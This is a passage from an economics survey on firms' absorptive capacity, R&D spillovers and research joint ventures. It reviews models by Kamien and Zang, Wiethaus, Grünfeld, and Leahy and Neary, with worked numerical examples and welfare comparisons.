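The weakest part of the test is the inference that the type of science an industry uses shows how hard outside knowledge is to learn. Industries that use a lot of basic science may also differ from others in how much an advance in knowledge is worth. Cohen and Levinthal give the example that an advance promises much larger product improvements in semiconductors than in steel. A semiconductor firm might therefore spend heavily on research because the returns are high, even if outside results were easy to understand.

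The division into basic and applied sciences also took some judgement. Levin and colleagues had classed geology as basic, but Cohen and Levinthal moved it to the applied group because of its methods and its heavy use in the extractive industries. Computer science, which they classed as applied, had a coefficient similar to those of some basic sciences. They suggest that the field was advancing so fast that it was hard to keep up with. That may well be true, but they had named several causes of difficulty and measured only one, which makes it easy to explain an exception afterwards.

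The data compare industries over one short period, so they don't show what happens when an industry's learning environment changes. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a firm with a large chemistry laboratory is likely to have an R&D manager who thinks chemistry is relevant. The timing doesn't rule this out, because Levin and colleagues first reported the survey in 1983, several years after the research spending that the ratings are supposed to explain. The sample of 1,719 business units also contains less information about learning than its size suggests, because all the units in a line of business share the same average ratings, which leaves at most 151 learning environments to compare.

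Graevenitz argues that there is a more basic problem: studies of absorptive capacity up to 2004 had tested only whether a firm's own research and outside research are complements, so that more of one raises the return to the other. They could be complements because a firm's own research helps it learn from outside research, but also because one firm's discoveries make the next firm's research more productive. He says the second reason may apply in electronics, computers and aircraft, where innovation is cumulative.

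For example, suppose a battery maker invents an electrode that works at a higher voltage and publishes everything about it in terms any engineer can follow. Its competitors now have a good reason to look for an electrolyte that can withstand that voltage. The spillover raises their R&D, even though none of them needed a laboratory to understand the invention. Cohen and Levinthal's regressions could give the same results in such an industry as in one where firms do research to learn.

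## The case that firms choose how much to absorb and reveal

In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a battery maker decides how much research to do, but the industry determines how much of it leaks out and how hard it is to learn. In practice, a firm has some influence over both the leakage and the difficulty. It can study electrolytes that every battery maker uses, or one that works only with its own electrodes. If it studies the common electrolytes, its chemists and its rivals will understand each other's discoveries. If it studies its own, it will learn little from rivals and reveal little to them.

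On this view, a firm's absorptive capacity is partly a strategic choice. Each firm chooses its research knowing that rivals will learn from it and respond. Economists have modelled these choices in several ways, and their results often conflict.

### Choosing a topic before a budget

Kamien and Zang (2000), in *Meet me halfway*, model two competing firms that make three decisions in turn:

1. Each firm chooses an R&D approach, anywhere from broad to firm-specific.
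2. Knowing both approaches, each firm chooses its R&D budget.
3. Knowing both budgets, each firm chooses its output.

The solution works backwards from the last stage, starting with the output each firm would choose for any pair of budgets. Those outputs determine the best budgets for any pair of approaches, and those budgets determine the best approaches.

A firm's knowledge in this model, as reproduced by Wiethaus (2005), in *Business Strategies Towards the Creation, Absorption and Dissemination of New Technologies*, is

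z = x + (1 − δ)(1 − δ′) · β · x^δ · X^(1 − δ)

where x is the firm's own R&D and X is its rival's. The difficulty of absorption, δ, is now something the firm sets through its choice of approach. It is 0 for a fully broad approach and 1 for a fully firm-specific one, and δ′ is the rival's choice. If either firm is fully specific, one of the brackets is zero and nothing flows in either direction.

The last part of the formula is a kind of average of the two firms' R&D. Suppose both firms take a halfway approach, with δ at 0.5, and the rival does 16 units of research. Before multiplying by β, a firm that does 16 units itself can use 4 of the rival's, one that does 4 can use 2, and one that does 1 can use 1. A firm that does no R&D can use nothing unless its approach is fully broad. In that case δ is 0 and x drops out of the absorption term, so the firm can still use its rival's results.

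This formula avoids one of Leahy and Neary's objections to the two-faces model, that a small laboratory could use the same share of its rivals' results however much research the rivals did. If a rival increases its research from 16 units to 64, a firm doing 1 unit can use 2 of the rival's units instead of 1, so the usable share falls from about 6% to 3%.

Kamien and Zang find that firms acting separately choose fully specific approaches whenever β is above zero. Neither wants to help its competitor, so each makes its research useless to the other and gives up what it could have learned. But firms in an RJV that maximises joint profit choose fully broad approaches, because anything that benefits one partner now benefits both.

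The RJV result does not fit well with the idea that consortium members keep laboratories in order to absorb. A fully broad approach is the one case in the model where absorption requires no research. The partners still have laboratories because, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, R&D gets more expensive the more of it a single firm does.

### Why rivals might want to leak

Wiethaus argues that firms may also choose identical R&D approaches without a research joint venture (RJV). He first examines why specific approaches are an equilibrium. If a firm's rival has a fully specific approach, no knowledge will flow between them whatever the firm does, so the firm neither gains nor loses by broadening its own approach. Both firms could therefore remain with specific approaches even though neither has a positive reason to.

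We can use the earlier duopoly to calculate what the firms might gain by moving together. The price is 20 minus total output, the starting unit cost is 10 and R&D costs x². Wiethaus's formulas give the following results for each firm.

| Approaches | R&D | Fall in unit cost | R&D bill | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm-specific | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Identical, β = 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
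| Identical, β = 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 16.3 |

In the last row, each firm does half as much research as in the first but has the same unit cost, because it gets the other half from its rival. Customers pay the same price in both cases, so the firms keep what they save on research.

When no R&D results leak between two competing firms, each has a strong reason to outspend the other, since a cost advantage wins customers. Both spend heavily and neither gets ahead. If they adopt identical R&D approaches, results leak and most of the gain from outspending a rival disappears, so both can spend less. As Wiethaus puts it, they commit themselves to weak protection of their own results.

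He divides the effect of a broader approach into two parts. The broader approach gives the firm free cost reductions, and it makes the rival do less research. When less than half of the research spills over, the rival's research hurts the firm on balance, so both effects benefit the firm. Above half, the rival's research helps the firm, so discouraging it hurts the firm. The free cost reductions still outweigh this harm in almost every case. In the example, firms hold back from fully identical approaches only if β is above about 0.96, and then only slightly.

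This simple version leaves out the firm's own R&D as a source of absorptive capacity, so Wiethaus also went back to Kamien and Zang's original formula. He could not solve it exactly, but simulations gave the same two equilibria, one where firms choose specific approaches and one where they choose broad ones. Firms earn more with broad approaches. He reports that Kamien and Zang agreed that part of their calculation was incorrect in general.

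Wiethaus's real-world example comes from Kwanghui Lim's study of chip makers. IBM, Intel, AMD, Motorola and other competitors all switched to copper for the tiny wires that connect a chip's parts, and used the same process to deposit it, although they had alternatives. This fits the model, but copper conducts electricity better than aluminium, and firms may pick the same good technology without wanting to leak knowledge to each other. Work by Eric von Hippel and Stephan Schrader, which Wiethaus also cites, gives better evidence for mutual exchange. They found that engineers trade information with employees of rival firms, provided they expect something comparable in return.

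The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a firm can't absorb knowledge without revealing its own. In Wiethaus's simple model, a broader R&D approach increases both flows equally, so two identical firms always earn the same profit and want the same amount of leakage. He mentions a 1999 model by Joanna Poyago-Theotoky in which firms control only what they reveal, and competitors in that model reveal nothing. Real firms can choose a broad approach and also limit what they reveal. For example, a battery maker might work on the industry's standard electrolyte and send its chemists to every conference, but publish nothing.

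A more basic problem is that this formula, like the two-faces model, ignores duplication. Two laboratories with identical approaches are the most likely to discover the same thing, so ignoring duplication makes identical approaches look better than they are.

Even so, the model suggests why consortium members have their own chemists study the same electrolytes as the common laboratory. A shared topic may let members understand each other's work. However, in the model, firms with a shared topic do less research than firms with private ones, so it explains what members study in-house better than how much research they do.

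### When better learning means less research

Grünfeld drops the choice of approach. In his two-stage duopoly, a firm's own R&D sets the share of its rival's research that it can use:

γ = (γ₀ + ax) / (1 + ax)

As in the two-faces model, γ is absorptive capacity, and γ₀ is its value for a firm that does no research. The learning parameter a sets how fast a firm's research raises γ above γ₀. It is unrelated to the a in Cohen and Levinthal's condition. When γ₀ is zero and a is 1/s, this is the formula used earlier for the four battery makers.

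| Own R&D x | a = 0.1, γ₀ = 0 | a = 1, γ₀ = 0 | a = 1, γ₀ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 29% | 80% | 85% |
| 9 | 47% | 90% | 93% |

When a is higher, a firm learns more from each unit of research. In Grünfeld's simulations, whether this leads firms to do more research depends on the size of the market, m, which is the highest price any customer would pay minus the unit cost before research. The next table gives R&D per firm when γ₀ is zero.

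| Market size m | No spillovers | a = 0.1 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 13 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 80 | 68 | 44 | 40 |

In the smallest market, firms do the most research when learning is strongest, but in the largest market they do the most when there are no spillovers, and strong learning cuts their research in half.

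The reason is that absorptive capacity has a ceiling. In a large market a cost reduction applies to more units, so firms do a lot of research whatever the spillovers. With a = 1 and a market of 10, each firm can already use 87% of its rival's results, so another unit of R&D would add little to what it can learn from the rival. But the rival can also use 87% of whatever the firm discovers, so the firm still has nearly as much reason to limit its R&D as it would if the rival could use everything.

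The incentive to do research in this model is proportional to 2 − γ + 2γ(1 − γ). The first part, 2 − γ, is the incentive from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, with γ in place of β. The rest is the learning gain, which is largest when firms can use half of each other's research. The expression equals 2 without spillovers, 2.12 when γ is 0.2, 2 again when γ is 0.5, and 1.28 when γ is 0.9. Actual R&D stays above its no-spillover level beyond γ = 0.5, until γ reaches about 0.83, because lower costs also lead firms to produce more, so research saves money on more units.

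Grünfeld disagrees with Cohen and Levinthal less than it seems, despite presenting this as a challenge to them. By Cohen and Levinthal's rule, spillovers in this duopoly stop raising the return on R&D once γ passes 0.5, exactly the point where the incentive described earlier falls below 2. A "strong" learning effect in Grünfeld means that a little research is enough to understand almost everything, which Cohen and Levinthal would call an easy field. They too expected firms to do less research in easy fields.

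Grünfeld also proves a result that supports them. Suppose firms in two industries use the same share of each other's research, but firms in only one of the industries have to do their own research to get it. Those firms always do more R&D than firms in the other industry. The need to absorb therefore adds to in-house research, but it may not add enough to make up for the discouraging effect of the leakage.

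The comparison with no spillovers has a technical weakness, because the equilibrium without spillovers fails Grünfeld's own stability test at every market size. If one firm did slightly more research than its equilibrium amount, the other would cut back by four times as much, and they would move further apart. This happens because he sets the cost of R&D rather low, at x²/2. If the cost is x² instead, the no-spillover equilibrium is stable and the pattern still holds, although the turning point comes earlier, when γ is about 0.69.

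### Separate budgets for inventing and absorbing

In all these models, a firm that wants to learn has to do research that its rivals can also learn from. Wiethaus questions whether that is realistic. A firm can take apart a competitor's product, test a published result or train its staff without producing anything new for others to copy. He cites a 1981 study by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, who put the average cost of imitating an innovation at about 65% of the cost of creating it. That figure includes spending on factories and marketing, though, so a large part of it is not research.

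In *A strategic investment game with endogenous absorptive capacity*, Hammerschmidt (2006) models firms that do two kinds of R&D. Inventive R&D lowers a firm's costs directly and leaks to its rival. Absorptive R&D only raises the firm's ability to use what leaks from the rival. When spillovers rise, firms spend more on absorptive R&D because there is more to absorb. Grünfeld, describing an earlier version of the model, adds that inventive R&D falls and that total R&D may rise or fall.

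Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, uses the same split between inventive and absorptive research, with more general assumptions about demand and costs. Firms again tend to invent less and absorb more as spillovers rise, but invention falls by more than absorption rises, so total R&D declines. Bae also explains that firms are always tempted to spend heavily on absorptive research because it lowers only their own costs and so lets them take sales from a competitor, whereas inventive research may help the competitor too.

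In Wiethaus's version of the split model, much depends on how hard absorption is. A firm that does w units of absorptive R&D gains β · w^δ · X^(1 − δ) from its rival's inventive R&D, X. The table uses the same prices and costs as the duopoly above, with each kind of R&D costing the square of its amount.

| Spillover β | Inventive / absorptive R&D, δ = 0.2 | R&D bill | Inventive / absorptive R&D, δ = 0.8 | R&D bill |
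| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.9 / 0 | 8.2 | 2.9 / 0 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 / 0.5 | 7.8 | 2.9 / 0.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 / 0.8 | 7.0 | 3.0 / 1.4 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 / 3.0 | 19.6 |

When absorption is easy, greater spillovers lead to less invention, more absorption and a smaller total, as in Bae's results. When absorption is hard, all three rise with spillovers. Wiethaus explains that the difficulty protects inventors, because rivals must spend a lot to use their findings, and that the knowledge firms do absorb lowers their costs and leads them to produce more.

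The right-hand side of the table is somewhat suspect because, with δ at 0.8, halving the rival's research reduces what a firm absorbs by only 13%. Absorptive R&D then hardly depends on the rival's research and works more like private invention that never leaks. Kamien and Zang's formula avoids this because its extra factor of 1 − δ shrinks the whole flow of knowledge as absorption gets harder.

Kaiser's *R&D with Spillovers and Endogenous Absorptive Capacity* (2002) extends Kamien and Zang's model, keeping a single R&D budget and making absorption depend on it. According to Bae, its main result is that firms spend more on R&D when their research becomes less general, provided it was broad enough to begin with or they were already spending a lot. This agrees with the idea that firms compete harder in R&D when their research topics are private than when they are common.

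If the split is right, a battery maker in a consortium might want its laboratory to have fewer people trying to discover new electrolytes and more people testing and adapting those that others discover. It is unclear how far a firm can separate these jobs. Cohen and Levinthal thought that learning from others' discoveries takes nearly the same ability as making them, which would make a purely absorptive laboratory hard to run.

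### Absorptive capacity as a threat

A firm may also want absorptive capacity because it affects potential entrants. Wiethaus models a monopolist that first builds an ability to copy, after which the monopolist and a possible entrant each decide how hard to try for an innovation. He measures absorptive capacity by the probability that the monopolist could immediately copy the entrant's innovation, and calls it excess if the monopolist would not need it without the threat of entry.

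In one of his examples, the monopolist earns 6 with its old technology and would earn 10 with the new one. An entrant that alone has the new technology takes the whole market and earns 10. If both firms have it, they compete on price until neither makes a profit. A probability p of innovating costs 7.5p². His formulas then give these probabilities:

| Monopolist could copy | Monopolist innovates | Entrant innovates | Entrant takes the market | Anyone innovates |
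| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 11% | 59% | 53% | 64% |
| 70% | 23% | 15% | 4% | 35% |
| 100% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The monopolist never profits from copying here, because a price war follows. The ability to copy is valuable only because the entrant knows about it and tries less hard to innovate. The monopolist then has a better chance of being the only firm with the new technology, so it tries harder. There are fewer innovations overall, because the entrant reduces its effort by more than the monopolist increases its own.

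If two firms can share the market profitably, the monopolist is also tempted to wait and copy. Suppose each firm would earn 4 with the new technology, and a monopolist left with the old technology would earn 1. Raising the chance of copying from zero to 70% then lowers the monopolist's chance of innovating from 23% to 19%, and the entrant's from 58% to 36%.

Wiethaus illustrates the idea with Microsoft and Netscape. Microsoft's browser was clearly worse than Netscape's in 1995 and 1996, but Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on browser software and had the better product by September 1997. The case illustrates well how a dominant firm can catch up, but it is weak as an example of deterrence, because Netscape did enter and Microsoft also gave its browser away and tied it to Windows.

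The deterrence argument gives a battery maker a reason to keep chemists even if the chemists never use a report from the common laboratory. The argument is weaker for a group of firms than for a monopolist. If one consortium member can copy any newcomer's battery, the newcomer may stay away, which benefits all the members, so each would prefer another member to pay for the chemists. Wiethaus raises this free-rider problem as a question for later work. He also leaves out the cost of building absorptive capacity, so his model can't show how large a laboratory would be worth keeping as a deterrent.

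### Why the models disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of formula. Suppose a firm does 1 unit of research and its rival does 100. Grünfeld's formula, with a = 1 and γ₀ = 0, lets the firm use 50 of the rival's units. Kamien and Zang's gives 2.5 if both firms' approaches are set halfway. Wiethaus's simple model of approaches gives 25, even if the firm does no research. The economists chose these formulas mainly because they have sensible limits and are workable, and none of them measured how much a real laboratory can learn.

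Whether market size matters depends on the formula for absorption. In Grünfeld's model, a larger market makes firms do more research, but the amount they need to understand their rival stays the same, so they reach the ceiling on absorption. In Kamien and Zang's model, that amount grows with the rival's research. If the market becomes ten times as large, both firms do ten times as much R&D but use the same share of each other's results and choose the same approaches. Grünfeld's assumption seems better for a stable body of knowledge that a firm can master once, while Kamien and Zang's seems better where a larger industry produces more results to read.

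Some results depend more than others on the order of moves. In Kamien and Zang's game, firms choose their approach before their budget. Bae finds this awkward because both affect absorptive capacity, and so has firms choose inventive and absorptive R&D at the same time. An early choice can influence a rival only if the rival sees it and believes the firm will stick to it. Wiethaus's case for identical approaches does not depend on such influence. In the duopoly example with β at 0.5 or 1, identical approaches are still an equilibrium if firms choose topics and budgets at the same time, because the free cost reductions alone make a common topic worthwhile.

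Deterrence works only if the monopolist builds its absorptive capacity before the entrant decides how hard to try, and the entrant knows that capacity exists. If the entrant could not tell whether it existed, a monopolist facing a price war would have no reason to pay for the ability to copy.

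## What costly absorption does to the case for joint research

Leahy and Neary tried to avoid these conflicts by proving what they could without choosing a formula for absorption. They asked whether governments should still encourage joint research if firms must do their own research to use each other's results.

### Two effects of costly absorption

In their model, a firm's unit cost depends on its own R&D, x, and on y, the part of its rivals' R&D that it can use. That part depends on x, on the rivals' total R&D, X, and on the difficulty of absorption, δ:

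unit cost = c(x, y), where y = y(x, X, δ)

Leahy and Neary assume little about these functions. A firm can use all of its rivals' research when δ is 0 and none when δ is 1. When δ is in between, the firm can use more if either it or its rivals do more research.

Suppose a firm does one more unit of R&D. This lowers its cost directly and also lets it use u more units of its rivals' work, each worth β. In total, the extra unit is worth 1 + βu. Now suppose the rivals do one more unit, of which the firm can use v. That is worth βv. The ratio of the two is the effective spillover coefficient:

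effective spillover = βv / (1 + βu)

Since u is at least zero and v is at most one, this ratio can't exceed β. Costly absorption therefore makes a firm's own research more valuable and its rivals' research less valuable by comparison.

For an example, Leahy and Neary take a formula from an early version of Kamien and Zang's paper:

y = (1 − δ) · x^δ · X^(1 − δ)

When two firms do equal amounts of research, u is δ(1 − δ) and v is (1 − δ)². If β is 1, the effective spillover is (1 − δ)² / (1 + δ(1 − δ)). The figures below come from this formula.

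| Difficulty δ | Share of rival's research a firm can use | Value of one more unit of own R&D | Value of one more unit of rival's R&D | Effective spillover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 1.19 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 1.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

As absorption gets harder, the effective spillover falls much faster than the share of research a firm can use. At a difficulty of 0.25, a firm can use three quarters of its rival's existing research but only 56% of the rival's next unit, because its own laboratory has not grown to match. The firm's own next unit is also worth 1.19, which lowers the effective spillover further.

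The value of own research rises and then falls, as it did for the four battery makers in the two-faces model.

### Sharing results and sharing a budget

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms that set their R&D together do more of it when the spillover, β, is above 0.5. When absorption is hard, the same threshold applies to the effective spillover. As absorption gets harder, one firm's research helps its rival less but still makes the firm a tougher competitor, so partners who set a joint budget are more likely to cut research.

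As the difficulty of absorption, δ, rises, β has to be higher for cooperation to increase research. For two equal firms, the formula gives a threshold for β of 0.5 when absorption takes no effort, 0.65 when δ is 0.1 and 0.89 when δ is 0.2. If δ is above about 0.23, even a β of 1 is not enough. For four equal firms, like the battery makers, that limit on δ is about 0.13.

Costly absorption undermines the usual optimistic argument that spillovers between consortium members must be above the threshold because the members share their results. An agreement to share can raise β to 1, but it doesn't change δ.

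Leahy and Neary prove that, for any β, if absorption is difficult enough, an RJV with full sharing is worse for society than competing firms that share nothing. Their only further condition is that cooperation lowers welfare when there are no spillovers. Their argument is that if results are impossible to absorb, sharing them changes nothing, and cooperating only makes the firms do less research and produce less. The same must be true when absorption is almost impossible. But the proof doesn't establish how hard absorption has to be, which depends on the formula and the market.

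The next table applies the formula to the earlier duopoly, with the same prices and costs, assuming β is 0.5 without sharing and 1 with sharing.

| Difficulty δ | Arrangement | R&D per firm | Profit per firm | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No sharing, separate budgets | 2.2 | 14.8 | 69 |
| 0 | Sharing, separate budgets | 1.4 | 16.3 | 69 |
| 0 | Sharing, joint budget | 4.0 | 20.0 | 112 |
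| 0.25 | No sharing, separate budgets | 3.0 | 13.2 | 71 |
| 0.25 | Sharing, separate budgets | 3.1 | 16.8 | 87 |
| 0.25 | Sharing, joint budget | 2.9 | 16.8 | 85 |
| 0.5 | No sharing, separate budgets | 3.3 | 11.1 | 67 |
| 0.5 | Sharing, separate budgets | 4.0 | 12.4 | 82 |
| 0.5 | Sharing, joint budget | 2.2 | 14.8 | 69 |

When absorption takes no effort, a joint budget is very valuable, because firms that share everything but budget separately do little research and wait for each other's results. At a difficulty of 0.25, firms have to do their own research to benefit from sharing, so this waiting mostly stops and a joint budget adds nothing. At 0.5, sharing raises welfare from 67 to 82, but adding a joint budget lowers it to 69. Above about 0.59, welfare is higher when firms neither share nor budget jointly than when they do both.

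Leahy and Neary compare the first arrangement with the third, so their result combines the effects of sharing and joint budgeting. In this example, sharing is harmless or beneficial, and all the damage comes from the joint budget. So costly absorption is a stronger argument against letting rivals set their research budgets together than against letting them share results. But at a difficulty of 0.5, the firms prefer the joint budget because it raises their profits from 12.4 to 14.8.

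The battery makers' consortium is somewhere between the last two arrangements. Its members agree on a budget for the common laboratory but each decides how much to spend in-house.

The case for joint research also depends on whether partners can make absorption easier. Leahy and Neary treat the difficulty of absorption, δ, as given, whereas in Kamien and Zang's model the members of a research joint venture choose research approaches that reduce it to zero. If a consortium can do that, by agreeing on common methods or lending each other staff, the original case for joint budgets holds again.

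### When firms would rather not share

Correani, Garofalo and Pugliesi (2015), in *R&D Cooperation in Regular Networks with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, study many firms that compete in the product market and share R&D results without a joint budget. Any two firms can agree to share, but each sets its own R&D. One version of the model uses the same formula as Leahy and Neary.

With ten firms in that version, if δ is 0.3 or more, profits are highest when no firm shares, but welfare is highest when every firm shares with all nine others. When δ is 0, welfare is highest when each firm shares with only five others, because too much free knowledge discourages research.

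The same conflict appears in the duopoly if absorption is hard enough. At a difficulty of 0.75, sharing with separate budgets lowers each firm's profit from 10.1 to 9.8 but raises welfare from 62 to 68. Both firms spend more on research, partly to use each other's results, and most of the savings go to customers because the firms compete.

Leahy and Neary conclude that costly absorption weakens the case for encouraging RJVs. But in the model of Correani and colleagues, it strengthens the case for encouraging firms to share, as long as they keep separate budgets, because they may not want to share without encouragement. However, in the main version of that model, which uses a formula like Grünfeld's, firms can all be best off when nobody shares, yet some pair of firms would still gain by starting to share.

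### Public research and the fear of helping rivals

Like Cohen and Levinthal, Leahy and Neary include knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research, which a firm can use only if it does its own R&D. This makes an extra unit of the firm's own research more valuable.

For example, at a difficulty of 0.25 and with full sharing, one more unit of own research is worth 1.19 and one more unit of the rival's is worth 0.56. If the extra unit of own research also lets a firm use public results worth 0.3, its value rises to 1.49 and the effective spillover falls from 0.47 to 0.38.

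Public research gives a firm more to gain from each unit of its own R&D, so the fear of helping rivals discourages research less, even though the firm's results still leak to them. Leahy and Neary see this as an extra benefit of raising the general level of research expertise. Public research also lets governments avoid picking which firms to subsidise. It further weakens the case for joint budgets, because it moves the effective spillover further below 0.5.

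All this assumes that when there is more public research to learn from, a firm's own research helps it learn at least as much as before. That is plausible if universities work out how electrolytes decay and companies use the theory to design better ones. But if a public laboratory finds the electrolyte that firms were looking for, some of the firms' own research becomes pointless, and the result could be reversed. Leahy and Neary also leave the cost of public research out of their calculation.

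### A weaker effect in large markets

In Grünfeld's model, costly absorption raises the share of each other's research that firms must be able to use before a research joint venture with a joint budget increases R&D, from 50% to about 62%.

This follows from the same rule as Leahy and Neary's result. When firms can use 62% of each other's research, another unit of own R&D is worth 1.24 in Grünfeld's model, and 0.62 divided by 1.24 is 0.5. But the two formulas give quite different effective spillovers for firms with the same absorptive capacity:

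| Share of rival's research a firm can use | Leahy and Neary's formula | Grünfeld's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 62% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Grünfeld's figures are higher because, in his model, the share of a rival's research that a firm can use stays the same as the rival does more. The firm doesn't need a larger laboratory to maintain that share. The difference is large enough to change the policy conclusion for firms that can use three quarters of each other's research.

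In Grünfeld's model, the higher threshold matters mainly in small markets. If the learning parameter a is 1, firms acting separately reach the 62% threshold when the market size is about 1.3. In a market of 10 they are well above it, so a joint budget would increase R&D. In Leahy and Neary's example, market size does not affect the threshold.

Grünfeld's welfare results also depend on market size. The table, calculated from his simulations, compares welfare without cooperation between firms to what it would be if there were no spillovers.

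| Market size | a = 0.1 | a = 1 | a = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

In small markets, welfare is highest when firms learn quickly from a little research. In large markets, it is highest when they learn slowly, because quick learners reach the ceiling on absorption while slower learners can still gain by doing research to learn.

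Welfare in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is at most 1.7 times its level without spillovers, and it peaks when the spillover rate β is about 0.70. Grünfeld found that, for every market size, some speed of learning gives higher welfare than that peak. So having to do research in order to learn doesn't necessarily make society worse off, since it can stop firms from waiting for free results. Joint budgets look less useful in these models partly because competing firms already do more research.

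### Less waste and less research

The results so far assume that a firm uses the same research to make its own inventions and to absorb other firms' knowledge. Wiethaus also compared cooperation with competition when firms budget separately for invention and absorption. Here are his results for β equal to 1, converted to the scale of the duopoly above.

| Difficulty δ | Inventive R&D: separate / joint | Absorptive R&D: separate / joint | Fall in unit cost: separate / joint |
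| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 3.7 / 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 / 2.0 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 4.8 / 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 / 1.7 | 3.0 / 1.2 | 6.3 / 3.0 |

Firms that cooperate always do less absorptive R&D, because it helps one partner at the other's expense. They increase inventive R&D only if results leak easily and are easy to absorb. When the difficulty of absorption is 0.2, β has to be nearly 0.8 before cooperation produces more invention. When the difficulty is 0.5, cooperation produces less invention even if β is 1.

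Wiethaus does find that partners divide their spending between inventing and absorbing so as to achieve a given cost reduction most cheaply, while firms acting alone spend too much on absorbing. Bae also finds that competing firms do too much absorptive research and too little inventive research, but suggests taxing the former and subsidizing the latter.

Wiethaus's figures suggest that competing firms waste little of their R&D spending. At a difficulty of 0.5, they could achieve the same cost reduction for about 4% less if they divided their spending as partners would. Cooperation also makes the cost reduction 27% smaller. Wiethaus left the full welfare comparison to later work, but in this example welfare is about 77 when firms act separately and 70 when they cooperate.

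Wiethaus presents this as a problem for European policy. He reports that the European Commission estimated it had funded more than 5,000 research joint ventures between 1994 and 1998, and that it paid up to half the costs of those it selected. He thinks relaxing competition law and subsidising cooperation may not always have been the right way to get competing firms to do more research, if that was the aim. His argument applies to direct competitors, and he allows that there may be other good reasons to support their joint research.

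Other models with costly absorption also make the benefit of cooperation conditional. In Kaiser, cooperating firms do more R&D only if spillovers are large enough, and the effect depends heavily on how strongly the firms compete. *Cooperating firms in inventive and absorptive research* (Ben Youssef, Breton and Zaccour, 2011) splits R&D in the same way as Wiethaus, but some knowledge also passes between firms without absorptive research. In this model, the strength of learning has almost no effect on inventive R&D or profits, perhaps because the firms depend less on absorptive research.

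### Unequal partners, risk and time

Leahy and Neary's general results cover many firms competing in either price or output, but assume the firms are identical. Differences between them could matter a lot. If δ is 0.5, β is 1, and one laboratory is four times as large as the other, the formula gives an effective spillover of 0.44 for the larger firm and 0.08 for the smaller one, instead of 0.20 for both. The larger firm can use everything its partner discovers, while the smaller can use only a quarter of the larger firm's results. If the gap were any wider, the formula would imply that the larger firm uses more research than its partner has done, so it is not suitable for very unequal partners.

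Unequal firms may also disagree about whom to work with. *Partner Selection in R&D Cooperation* models three firms with different costs and finds that a firm prefers its more efficient competitor as a partner when spillovers are low and the less efficient one when they are high. Sang, Wang and colleagues model unequal firms with absorptive capacity and research that may fail. They find that firms invest more in R&D when absorptive capacity, spillovers or the chance of success is higher. Grünfeld, by contrast, finds that better learning can reduce research.

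Most of the other models leave out failure. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) points out that in Kamien and Zang's model every research approach is certain to succeed, and approaches differ only in how much knowledge leaks. When projects can fail, partners have another reason to coordinate, which is to avoid all choosing the same approach. A model in which firms choose only how much to spend can't include this benefit.

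The models are also static, in that firms do their research once and then sell once. Two newer models let research continue over time, although they are mainly about spillovers and not the cost of absorbing them. In Kobayashi (2015), each firm's research adds to a stock of knowledge, and competition still produces more R&D than cooperation when spillovers are small. Samano, Santugini and Zaccour (2017), in *Dynamics in research joint ventures and R&D collaborations*, allow for luck and for firms with different costs, and find that long-run welfare is highest under an RJV. It would be useful to know whether that result holds when firms have to invest to learn. Because learning is cumulative, cutting a laboratory's budget could do more harm over many years than it appears to in a static model.

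In Leahy and Neary's model, all research makes an existing product cheaper to make. They chose this because it seemed to fit the industries where researchers had found absorptive capacity to be important, from cars to microelectronics and drugs. But a battery with twice the range might bring in new customers instead of taking them from a rival, and then one firm's success would do its partner less harm. They also define welfare as profits plus the gain to consumers in that one market, which leaves out any reduction in battery fires and anything other industries learn from the research.

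The most important omission for consortia is again duplicated research. If four battery makers would otherwise each run the same experiment, a common laboratory could run it once, so a smaller total budget would not necessarily mean fewer discoveries.

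## The case that research and publication buy entry to outside science

Some economists think that firms do research, and let their scientists publish it, partly to get those scientists into conversations with outside scientists, who choose whom they talk to. A professor who finds that an electrolyte decays in an odd way might mention it to a battery chemist a year before publishing it, but probably only to one who might have something useful to say in return. The models of costly absorption leave out this choice. In them, any firm with enough researchers can use what leaks out of other laboratories.

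Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, argued that a firm may be able to keep up with a research community only by taking part in it, which would make in-house research a "ticket of admission" to outside science. The paper also gave other explanations. Large, established companies can wait a long time for a return, and basic research can convince a government customer that a firm is competent. Firms also make some basic discoveries by accident. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson were trying to get rid of noise in a radio antenna at Bell Labs when they found the radiation left over from the early universe.

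Doing research and publishing it could help a firm draw on outside science in at least three ways. Research helps the firm's staff understand what outsiders have found, as Cohen and Levinthal argue. It also gives the firm findings to trade with outside scientists for news, materials or advice. And a firm that lets its staff publish can recruit scientists who want to stay known in their field.

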